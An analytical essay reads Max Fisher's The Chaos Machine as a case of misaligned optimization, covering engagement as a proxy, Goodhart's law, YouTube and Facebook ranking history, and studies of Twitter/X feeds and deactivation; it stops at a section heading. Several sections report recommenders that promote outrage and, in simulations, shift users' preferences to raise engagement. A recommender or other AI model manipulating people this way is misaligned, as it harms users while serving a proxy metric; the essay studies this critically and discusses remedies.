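# Max Fisher's The Chaos Machine read as a case of misaligned optimization

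## What does The Chaos Machine say that social media algorithms did?

*The Chaos Machine* is a 2022 book by the American journalist Max Fisher about the effects of social media on politics and public life. Fisher, who covered international affairs for the New York Times, argues that Facebook, YouTube and their rivals built software to keep people online for as long as possible, and that this software spread outrage and conspiracy theories and helped cause mass violence in several countries. Fisher told the newsletter writer Walt Hickey, in *Max Fisher on The Chaos Machine*, that social media had looked like a business story until a reporting trip to Myanmar during the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. There, Fisher found that Facebook kept coming up in every part of what he was reporting on.

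In the prologue, reprinted by the radio programme Science Friday as *How Big Tech’s Obsession With Engagement Destabilized Society*, Fisher visits Facebook's headquarters in late 2018. A contractor who reviewed posts for the company had leaked more than 1,400 pages of its internal rulebooks to Fisher, and Facebook responded by offering interviews. Its executives talked freely about terrorists and hostile hackers, but when Fisher asked about dangers from the platform itself, "it was like a mental wall went up." Fisher had come to ask what happens when an ever larger share of politics, information and social life runs through systems designed to hold attention.

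### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Facebook's news feed and YouTube's column of suggested videos are examples. For every item it might show, the system predicts how likely the user is to click on it, watch it to the end, reply to it, or share it. It bases these predictions on records of what that user and millions of others did before. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each item, and puts the items with the highest totals at the top. The operator (the company that runs the system) sets the weights and can change them.

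Suppose an operator weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.3. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a post that insults the local football club and a 4% chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.45 and ranks above the photo, even though the system has no rule about insults.

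Engagement is the general name for these recorded responses, such as clicks, watch time, replies, shares and return visits. User value, meaning what a person would endorse having been shown rather than what they reacted to, is harder for the operator to record. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what its designers or users care about. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it as a target, as when schools teach to the test. The alignment problem, which is the same worry on a larger scale, is how to make an AI system pursue what people intend or value when they can only give it an objective that someone managed to write down.

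Fisher says operators push this proxy so hard for economic reasons. They sell advertisements, so they need hours of viewing, and their early investors wanted enormous audiences fast. In a book passage excerpted by NAB Amplify, Fisher points out that the number of seconds in a day never changes, while the amount of content competing for them doubles every year or so. On Science Friday's *Inside The ‘Chaos Machine’ Of Social Media* (2023), Fisher described the result as an arms race in which companies that had run out of easy ways to win attention turned to ever more sophisticated systems.

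### YouTube and watch time

Video success had usually been measured by views. In March 2012 YouTube announced that its suggestions would favour videos people kept watching. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared this to television, where a viewer might flip through twenty shows in an evening but would recommend to a friend only the ones they watched to the end. That October YouTube extended the change to search and reported that its experiments had led to "less clicking, more watching."

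The switch to watch time was, on its face, an attempt to fix a bad proxy. A misleading title can earn a click as easily as a good video can, but it is harder to fool someone for ten minutes. YouTube's *You know what's cool?* (2017) describes watch time as a better way to understand "whether a viewer really enjoyed it." YouTube was also open about wanting to grow. Its *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) noted that viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month while the average household spent several hours a day on television, so the site had a lot of growing to do. Watch time then rose by half each year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. In 2016 YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours a day, ten times the viewing of 2012, and credited AI recommendations, as Silicon Republic's *YouTube confirms users watch 1bn hours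 of video a day* (2017) reported.

Fisher tells part of this history through Guillaume Chaslot, a French AI specialist. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Chaos Machine*, Chaslot helped to build the recommender that raised watch time, and YouTube dismissed him in October 2013. The company cited poor performance, but Chaslot believed the real reason was his attempt to build a safer alternative. He later wrote software to record what YouTube recommended, and the Guardian used the resulting database to argue that the system had favoured Donald Trump in 2016. Of the recommendations that followed a search for either candidate, 55% helped Trump and 16% helped Hillary Clinton. The Internet Governance Project (2019), a group that studies internet policy, objected that Trump's supporters had simply uploaded more, citing 382 videos of Trump's campaign speeches in the database against 18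 of Clinton's. But the database recorded what YouTube recommended, so those counts cannot separate what people uploaded from what the system picked.

YouTube then moved to deep learning, a method in which large networks find their own patterns in data, which made it harder for engineers to tell why the system ranked one video above another. Over 2016 and 2017, YouTube also added a component called Reinforce. According to a passage quoted in Schreiner's review of *The Chaos Machine*, Reinforce "recommended users into unfamiliar subgenres" to see whether they would develop a new interest.

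In a 2019 New York Times investigation, which SBS republished as *How YouTube radicalised Brazil*, Fisher and his colleague Amanda Taub had described what they thought happened next. A system that maximizes watch time tries out videos and keeps promoting those that hold people's attention. Conspiracy theories do this by provoking fear, doubt and anger. Because the channels that promote them cite one another, the system learns to recommend their videos together, so a claim from one source soon seems to come from a dozen. Matheus Dominguez, a 16-year-old learning guitar from online tutorials, was recommended an amateur guitar teacher who also ranted about feminists and schoolteachers. Further recommendations led him to Jair Bolsonaro, then a marginal far-right politician. YouTube said that by 2019 its recommender drove 70% of the time people spent on the site.

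### Anti-vaccine groups on Facebook

The second case begins in 2014 with Renée DiResta, a technology investor in Silicon Valley, who joined parenting groups on Facebook and found far more hostility to vaccines there than she met offline. According to SuperSummary's outline, she set up a pro-vaccine group, and Facebook then showed her overwhelmingly anti-vaccine results. Joining one anti-vaccine group led Facebook to recommend a series of others, each more extreme.

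Algorithms are only part of the explanation. Vincent Adam's *Book review* (2023) says that people who distrust vaccines spend more time online finding and sharing information, so they are much more prominent there than offline. Sharing takes one click, and there is less of the social pressure that might keep someone quiet at a school gate. The recommender adds to this effect. Suppose one parent in twenty rejects vaccines and spends ten times as long on the subject as each of the others. That parent accounts for about a third of the total hours. A system that maximizes hours can increase them by finding more such parents or creating them. DiResta drew much the same conclusion, that a mother absorbed in a conspiracy theory would spend far more time on the site than one who had accepted her doctor's advice and logged off.

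Adam writes that when outsiders reported the pattern to Facebook, the company gave what became its usual answer, that the platform was not to blame and that nothing should obstruct free expression.

Fisher blames the same mechanism for much worse harms. In Myanmar, where phones came with Facebook already installed and free to use, he says its algorithms boosted rumours and incitement against Muslims and so contributed to the 2017 genocide. In Sri Lanka, the subject of *Where Countries are Tinderboxes and Facebook is a Match* (Taub and Fisher, 2018), communal hatred filled the news feed and mobs attacked Muslims. In Brazil, YouTube's recommender built an audience for the far right before Bolsonaro won the presidency, and it showed parents videos that blamed the Zika virus on vaccines.

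Fisher does not claim that the platforms created any of these hatreds. He repeats to Hickey what a Sri Lankan politician said, "The germs are ours, but Facebook is the wind."

### Deliberate or learned

Fisher gives two explanations, sometimes within the same interview, for why social media algorithms promote outrage. In one, the companies did it on purpose. Fisher writes in a summary of *The Chaos Machine* for the Next Big Idea Club that they built their systems "to deliberately turn your greatest cognitive and emotional weaknesses against you." Fisher also told Hickey that platforms deliberately pick out outraged posts and push them in front of people.

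In the other version, no one is to blame. Later in the conversation with Hickey, Fisher says that the systems learned to home in on moral outrage and tribal feeling "even if the people designing them didn't deliberately design this in." The Next Big Idea summary also contains both versions. It describes deliberate design and, a few paragraphs later, a machine with "no one at the wheel."

In Fisher's account, the companies did not set out to promote outrage, but they chose to keep systems that they knew promoted it. When the host of Science Friday suggested that designers amplify division on purpose, Fisher corrected him, saying there is no "big dial" for outrage that Mark Zuckerberg turns up. Engineers wanted people to spend more time on the site, and the system learned to promote outrage because it had that effect. The companies then learned what was happening, partly from their own researchers,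 and for years changed nothing. An operator might weight a reply at ten times a like without intending to promote insults, but after a year of seeing insults at the top of the feed, it could hardly be unaware of the effect.

Only the discovery in the middle looks like a machine pursuing the wrong goal. The rest looks more like a factory whose owners know what goes into the river, a comparison Fisher also uses. Reviewers emphasized different parts of this account. Adam calls the algorithms' behaviour "mostly unexpected, yet rarely acted upon," while Glor (2025) takes Fisher to mean that the companies deliberately pointed readers to more and more extreme positions.

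### The evidence and its critics

Glor counts four kinds of evidence in the book (scholarly research, interviews, insider information and logic) and finds them convincing together. They differ a good deal in what they can prove. The leaked rulebooks show how Facebook told its moderators to treat posts, not how its software ranked them. Interviews with former insiders are better evidence of motives than of effects. The causal claim has to rest mainly on Fisher's reconstructions of particular outbreaks and on published studies, and reviewers disagree on this point.

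Harvey (2022), in *Review: The Inside Story of How Social Media Rewired Our Minds*, accuses Fisher of cherry-picking and of sometimes mistaking correlation for causation. One of Harvey's examples is a German study in which hostility to refugees eased during internet outages. Another is an experiment in which people who quit Facebook for four weeks became happier than those who did not. These are odd examples because outages presumably happen for reasons unrelated to refugees, which is why researchers value them as evidence of cause, and the Facebook experiment had a control group.

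Both studies compare people who have the platform, or the whole internet, with people who do not, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from the algorithm. Someone who gives up Facebook for a month gives up its recommender, but also the quarrels with relatives, the links to the news and the time spent on the site.

The Brazilian research, by contrast, isolated YouTube's recommender but did not measure its effect on people. Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch programmed a server to open a popular channel or search term, follow YouTube's top recommendations, follow the recommendations on those, and repeat this thousands of times. Videos about politics, and even entertainment, often led to right-wing conspiracy channels. When the newspaper version appeared, the Internet Governance Project objected that such work maps the links between videos and proves nothing about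 the effect on viewers or elections. The objection is a good one, since the study used a server instead of human viewers. YouTube said that its internal data contradicted the findings but declined to give the Times the data.

For the people in between, Fisher has mostly testimony, such as that of a local party official who called YouTube's autoplay "my political education." This testimony may well be accurate, but it comes from people whom the reporters sought out because they had moved to the far right. There is no count of those who saw the same videos and were not persuaded.

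Even reviewers who like the book are cautious about its causal claims. Adam grants that the chain of causes behind any one of these outbreaks is "hard to establish." A reviewer excerpted on Book Marks says that earlier genocides happened without Facebook and that untangling causes and effects will take years. The Kirkus review praises Fisher as a diligent reporter but finds the book's liberal perspective "occasionally too evident." Fisher partly agrees about cause, telling Hickey that polarization in the United States may have thirty causes, but that a product that makes it 10% or 30% worse still matters. The book's evidence supports the modest claim that social media makes polarization worse much better than it supports any particular percentage.

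### HAL 9000 and the off switch

Shaw notes in *The science of the Nudge* that Fisher had Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in mind while researching the book and returns to it repeatedly. In the film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and kills members of its crew until the last astronaut disconnects it. According to SuperSummary, the book's epilogue draws the comparison because people give a machine power over their welfare, its incentives diverge from theirs, and its makers assume that their own good intentions will keep it benevolent.

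Frances Haugen, the Facebook data scientist who leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, argued that the most effective single reform would be to turn off the algorithm, and Fisher observes that the longer people study social media, the more likely they are to agree. Miller, in *Are You Outraged Yet?*, thinks Fisher wants to switch off at least the recommenders, even if that makes the internet less engaging, and wishes only that the cure "didn't feel quite so unlikely." Harvey and the Kirkus reviewer think the proposal extends to the companies themselves, and Harvey calls it unworkable. Fisher sounded less sure in March 2023. He told Science Friday that people need social media too much for anyone simply to turn it off, and that it was too early to say whether regulation should treat it like tobacco or try to change the companies' incentives.

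It is also unclear how much would stop if platforms switched off their algorithms. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, argued that YouTube could remove its recommender entirely and still be one of the largest sources of far-right propaganda online, because so much of its pull comes from celebrity and community. Fisher's history gives this some support. When Facebook introduced the news feed in 2006, it was a running list of everything a user's friends had done on the site. Air Mail's *The Chaos Machine* recounts that it immediately filled with news of friends joining groups called "Against News Feed" and "I HATE FACEBOOK." Switching off the ranking would also leave the share button and like count in place, and Fisher blames the design of the platforms as a whole, not just their algorithms, as NAB Amplify notes.

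## Does maximizing engagement work against what users value?

Guillaume Chaslot warned people he knew at YouTube that its recommender kept leading to conspiracy theories. According to Fisher, in a passage collected in *The Chaos Machine Quotes*, they always answered, "If people click on this harmful content, who are we to judge?" Economists usually reason in a similar way, inferring what people want from what they choose (their revealed preferences) and putting less trust in what people say they want (their stated preferences). If a click shows what someone wants, then a recommender that maximizes clicks gives people what they value.

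The argument fails if people also click on things they would rather not have seen. How badly it fails depends partly on how hard the operator optimizes for clicks.

### How a proxy fails under optimization

Suppose that a post's engagement E is the sum of its quality Q and its provocation A:

E = Q + A

Quality and provocation each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across posts, with a mean of zero. They are independent, so provocative posts are on average no better or worse than calm ones. Quality has a variance of 1 and provocation a variance of 4, so posts differ more in how provocative they are than in how good they are. Engagement then has a variance of 5.

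If users value only quality, a post with engagement E has an expected value of E/5, because quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in engagement. A post with an engagement of 5 has, on average, a quality of 1 and a provocation of 4. Ranking by engagement still helps users a little, although it selects mostly for provocation.

Now suppose that provocation also harms the user, so that a post's value is Q − A/2. The same post is now worth 1 − 4/2 = −1, and the expected value of a post with engagement E is −E/5. The most engaging posts are therefore the worst on average, and users would do better with posts picked at random.

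The engagement data look identical in both cases. If each unit of provocation reduces the value to the user by c, the expected value is (1 − 4c)E/5, which is negative when c exceeds 1/4. An operator that records only engagement cannot tell whether c is above or below 1/4 for its users.

More intense selection increases the damage. Fisher asks readers to imagine a network that produces 200 posts a day when they have time for 100, so they see the most outraged half. As the number of posts doubles and doubles again, they see the most outraged quarter and then the most outraged eighth, even if nobody changes the algorithm. In the second version of the example, posts in the most engaging half are worth an average of −0.36 to the user, and posts in the most engaging eighth are worth an average of −0.74.

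The formula E/5 holds at every level of engagement only because the example uses normal curves. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same set-up, in which a measure equals the true goal plus some discrepancy, and prove that the result depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If the discrepancy is normal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring items fades very slowly. If extreme values are much more common than that, the correlation can turn negative. When extreme values are that common, a post that does fairly well is probably fairly good, but one that does ten thousand times better than usual has almost certainly benefited from a rare burst of attention, so its quality is probably about average.

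For discrepancies of this second kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows ten posts out of a thousand is selecting the top 1%, and likes and replies are unlikely to track value that closely.

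Creators also adapt to the metric. If provocation earns more engagement per hour of work than quality does, they will compete to be provocative. If the variance of provocation rises from 4 to 9, the expected quality of a post with engagement E falls from E/5 to E/10. Rewarding engagement therefore makes it a worse guide to quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops between an algorithm and its surroundings, including its users' preferences, can themselves produce the extreme discrepancies that make optimization harmful. In that case, an algorithm could pass every test on a fixed set of old data and still do badly once people start responding to it.

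### Inferring value from behaviour

An operator could keep using engagement data without treating every reaction as a sign that the user valued what they saw. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter with data from millions of users. They treated whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each behaviour as evidence about it. The method needs an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users do not value the tweets they click it on. With some further assumptions, their model could then estimate how likely a user was to have valued a tweet from everything else the user did with it. They found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click.

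Someone still has to choose the anchor, which determines what counts as value. Engagement figures can't show whether that choice was right, so the researchers had to judge their results qualitatively.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which an operator can serve users better and lose very little engagement. On each visit, a user sees two items and either picks one or leaves. Popular items are worth 1, on average, to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else. Engagement counts only whether the user picks something. If fans are rare enough, the operator maximizes engagement by never showing niche items, so it never learns who the fans are. The alternative policy starts by showing one item of each kind, then stops showing niche items to users whose choices suggest they are not fans.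 For an operator that cares almost as much about the next visit as about this one, this policy raised users' total utility by 53.4% and reduced engagement by 0.12%. An operator that cared only about the current visit would lose 10.6% of engagement.

The size of that gain depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If one user in a hundred is a fan of a niche item, the model assumes that fan values it at 99 and a popular item at 1. Also, nothing in the model provokes or misleads users, so they lose only because some items are never shown to them.

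*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) describes a more actively harmful case, in which engagement comes from dissatisfaction. Simulated users in a network play a game with their neighbours in which each can cooperate or cheat. Users with a cheating neighbour look for a new one, whom the recommender picks, and each switch counts as engagement. Recommending cheaters produced the most switches and recommending cooperators the fewest, because users who like their neighbours stop looking. The mother who takes her doctor's advice and logs off likewise reduces engagement. Carvalho then trained recommenders to maximize engagement and found that they generally, but not always, left the simulated society worse off than recommenders trained to spread cooperation.

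### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Researchers can't learn from a model whether real users are closer to E/5 or to −E/5, but they can ask the users. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

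The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily differ from one another). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 SD. The algorithm's selections were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Following angry people can't alone explain these differences, because both sets of tweets reflect the same choices about whom to follow.

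Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, rating them 0.06 SD higher, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what users wanted across the whole timeline, and for politics it favored tweets they wanted less. Both differences are small, and much smaller than the difference in anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, a large increase given how slightly they prefer its tweets.

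The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also compared the two timelines at a single moment, after people had spent years learning what the algorithm rewards. If that had already made everyone's tweets angrier, the chronological timeline would be angrier too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect.

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their basic values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and security. From each person they collected a feed of posts from followed accounts and the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then compare each person's stated values with the values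 in the posts available from followed accounts, and with the values that made X's algorithm more likely to pick a post.

People follow accounts that share their values (average correlation 0.302), but the values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' own (average −0.150). The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring for others.

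The researchers looked for the reason in what users did over the following day.

| Correlation with users' own stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X's algorithm counts the replies as interest, and more such posts follow. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, claims more broadly that users are more likely to engage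 with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that claim for likes and reposts, which make up most of the engagement.

The loop is plausible but untested. The evidence on individual behaviour comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and a repeat of the study found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.037) instead of a slightly negative one. People's professed values are also an imperfect guide to what they find valuable to see. Someone who ranks caring above security may still be glad to have seen a post about a burglary nearby. The Twitter study, which asked people about the tweets themselves, is better evidence of what they wanted to see, and its results were more mixed.

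### Facebook replaces one proxy with another

Facebook also had trouble with weights. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations among friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Like YouTube's switch to watch time, the change was meant to fix a bad proxy. But software can't easily recognize a meaningful interaction, so Facebook's software counted comments, shares and reactions instead. It therefore counted an angry argument as meaningful, just as it did a family congratulating a new graduate.

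In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal, based on documents Haugen leaked, that European political parties had complained to Facebook about the change. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

Emoji reactions had a similar history. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post the same year that Facebook had started in 2017 to count each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. A reaction takes more effort than a like, so it seemed to show that a post mattered more to people. Facebook's own researchers found that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company lowered the weight in steps and cut it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. Iyer, who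 worked at Facebook for more than four years on its effects on society, adds in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s Roles in the US 2020 Election* that the company also reduced the effect of comments and shares on all posts, and stopped optimizing for them on political ones.

The episode fits the worked example well, because the angry face was nearly pure A and Facebook lost little by removing it from the sum. The episode also suggests that an operator can find a bad component if it measures something besides engagement, as Facebook's researchers did when they checked for misinformation.

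### What the deactivation experiments can tell

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the Facebook experiment that Harvey cited against Fisher. The researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Fisher calls the changes "dramatic". He writes that people became happier and less anxious, and that the improvement was 25 to 40 percent of the effect of going to therapy, which he finds "stunning" for a four-week break.

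Fisher takes the percentages from the paper but adds the adjectives himself. The economists describe the improvement as small. It was about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the middle of the scale to roughly the 54th percentile. The "therapy" in the comparison also included self-help programmes, so 25 to 40 percent of its effect is less than it sounds.

A much larger successor found an even smaller effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, on *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. Some stayed off for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram, but the Instagram result missed the researchers' own threshold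 for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, they cite an average gain of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), a separate experiment, also found that people felt better after deactivating. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, at least for Facebook, but its size does not look "dramatic."

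Even a large effect from deactivation would be weak evidence about ranking, because people who deactivate give up the whole platform. In the 2025 study, people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. Many of those apps presumably also had recommenders that maximized engagement.

After going four weeks without Facebook in the 2018 experiment, people used it less than they had before and put a lower price on having it. Their earlier hours, which an operator would have counted as a sign of value, seem to have overstated what Facebook was worth to them once they had tried doing without it.

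Another experiment during the 2020 election kept people on Facebook but replaced their ranked feed with a chronological one. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, this cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Polarization did not fall significantly. Facebook's ranking in 2020 was evidently promoting uncivil content while limiting content from untrustworthy sources, so switching it off is a cruder remedy than Haugen's advice suggests.

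All these experiments change things for a few users but leave everyone else's feed and every creator's incentives the same. The Polish party would have a reason to change its posts if Facebook stopped rewarding outrage for everyone, but not if only some volunteers had a different feed. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* guesses that the total effect on polarization may be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Its author calls this a rough attempt, and it is best read as a reason not to treat the experiments' small results as an upper limit.

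### Asking people what they want

Ranking posts by what people say they want, instead of by engagement, would still rely on a proxy for what they value. People may give the answer that makes them look thoughtful, or mispredict what they will enjoy. Survey answers are also scarce, since a user who produces thousands of clicks may answer only a few questions.

Still, random error makes a survey a weaker measure of value without reversing it, whereas ranking by engagement can favor worse posts. In the version of the example where value is Q − A/2, a survey might measure value plus random error with a variance of 8, four times the variance of value itself. A post's expected value would then be a fifth of its survey score. Even with a survey this noisy, the top-ranked posts would be better than average, while the most engaging posts would be worse.

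*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) offers some evidence from real readers. They found recommendations based on what they actually wanted to read more tempting and more enjoyable at the time. But when recommendations were based on what they ideally wanted to read, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to use the service again. An operator that looked only at the first click would therefore have chosen the system people were less willing to return to, against its own interests.

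Some of the errors in stated preferences are systematic, however. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much towards the opposing one as Twitter's did. Users may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from, since there were only about twenty tweets and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users rank their feeds by the values they hold, which produced feeds quite unlike the engagement-driven ones. Epstein, who also worked on that project, told Stanford HAI that such feeds might do little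 more than echo personal tastes.

An echo chamber is a real danger, but a survey that leads to one may be measuring what users value perfectly well. Some people, on reflection, would endorse never hearing from the other party again. In their case the objection is to giving people what they value, and a better measure of it would not help. Milli and colleagues also tried a compromise ranking that followed users' stated preferences but broke ties in favour of tweets that were less hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

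## Do recommender systems change what people want?

An operator that ranks posts by clicks or survey answers assumes that users already want something and that its job is to find out what. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommenders also change what people want and get more clicks by doing so.

Russell considers a system that maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows. In a passage that Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Russell says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than simply to show people things they like.

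A recommender system can get more clicks from users who are more predictable. For example, a site might have equal numbers of football and cooking videos, and two users who would each click on half of them. One clicks at random, so the system gets 0.5 clicks per video whatever it shows. The other clicks on 90% of the football videos and 10% of the cooking videos, so the system can get 0.9 clicks per video by showing only football. The second user doesn't like any more videos than the first, but gives the system nearly twice as many clicks. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a system that can change its users' views can get more clicks by moving them towards the extremes.

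Russell claims that this incentive exists, that deployed systems act on it, and that it helps explain political extremism, including the "resurgence of fascism." These claims need different evidence. The incentive could exist without any current system being able to exploit it. Recommenders could also make people more extreme even if the change didn't improve the recommenders' performance.

### Why the training method matters

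Suppose a user clicks on mild political videos with probability 0.5 and on extreme ones with probability 0.2. After three extreme videos, the user comes to like them and clicks on them with probability 0.9. This is a preference shift, which happens when what the system shows a user changes what that user wants.

Over three steps, mild videos produce 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 expected clicks, and extreme ones produce 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Over ten steps, mild videos produce 5.0 expected clicks, while extreme ones produce 6.9, with 0.6 from the first three showings and 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 from the rest. Shifting the user produces more expected clicks in total over six or more steps.

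A myopic recommender, trained to maximize only the response to the next item, compares 0.5 with 0.2 and shows a mild video every time. A long-horizon recommender maximizes total engagement over many steps. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which lead to the most reward over time. Given enough data about users like this one, a long-horizon recommender would learn to accept lower engagement for three steps to get higher engagement over the next seven. Russell's argument therefore needs a long horizon, but the system he describes, which maximizes the probability of a click, could easily be myopic.

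A myopic recommender can still accidentally change what people want. If it shows this user three extreme videos while testing what they like, extreme videos will then get 0.9 and it will keep showing them. YouTube's Reinforce tested unfamiliar subgenres on people, so it could have had this effect whatever its training horizon.

Engineers can also reintroduce the incentive when they choose which version of a recommender to keep. Suppose they build two myopic recommenders, one of which tests unfamiliar videos more often and so converts more users. If they keep the version with more users returning after a month, they will tend to keep the one that converts more users, even though neither plans ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warn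 that changing the training regime can reveal it.

### Simulated users

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the incentive on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user had a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, and tended to pick items close to it. After seeing what the recommender offered, users drifted towards preferences that they expected it to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there.

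The researchers scored every recommender in three ways. The first score measured ordinary engagement. The second measured how much the same items would have appealed to the user's initial preferences. The third measured how much they would have appealed to the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked at random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to initial preferences | Appeal to preferences under a random feed |
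|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender moved users away from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. It got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, from items that had slightly negative value by the users' earlier preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

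The proposed penalty trains the recommender on the sum of all three scores, so converting someone to videos they would once have hated raises engagement but lowers the other two scores. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but an operator that sells advertising would disagree, because engagement falls 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower even than the myopic score.

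Designing the penalty also requires deciding which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that using a random feed as the standard for "natural" change is an approximation. It will penalize some harmless changes. If a good recommender gradually led someone to love opera, that person would on this measure look much like someone it had manipulated.

Experiments with simulated users can show that a long-horizon system will exploit an opportunity to shift preferences, but not that real people offer one. The researchers deliberately built such an opportunity into the simulation. An announcement by CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported that the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences," although the systems that did so were in the simulation. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans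 and Kasirzadeh, 2021) found similar behaviour with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, again on simulated users.

Later work has mostly refined the models and remedies. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) calculates how far opinions drift under different policies, in the short and long run, and how well each policy serves the user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on influence where Carroll and colleagues proposed a penalty. The cap limits the total difference between a user's expected preferences under the system and under some baseline, as well as the change in any one step. Enough extra engagement can outweigh a penalty but not a cap. In the ten-step example, a cap that kept the user's probability of clicking on extreme videos below 0.5 would remove any reason to show them. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment*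 notes that the right choice depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

### Is the effect large enough to matter?

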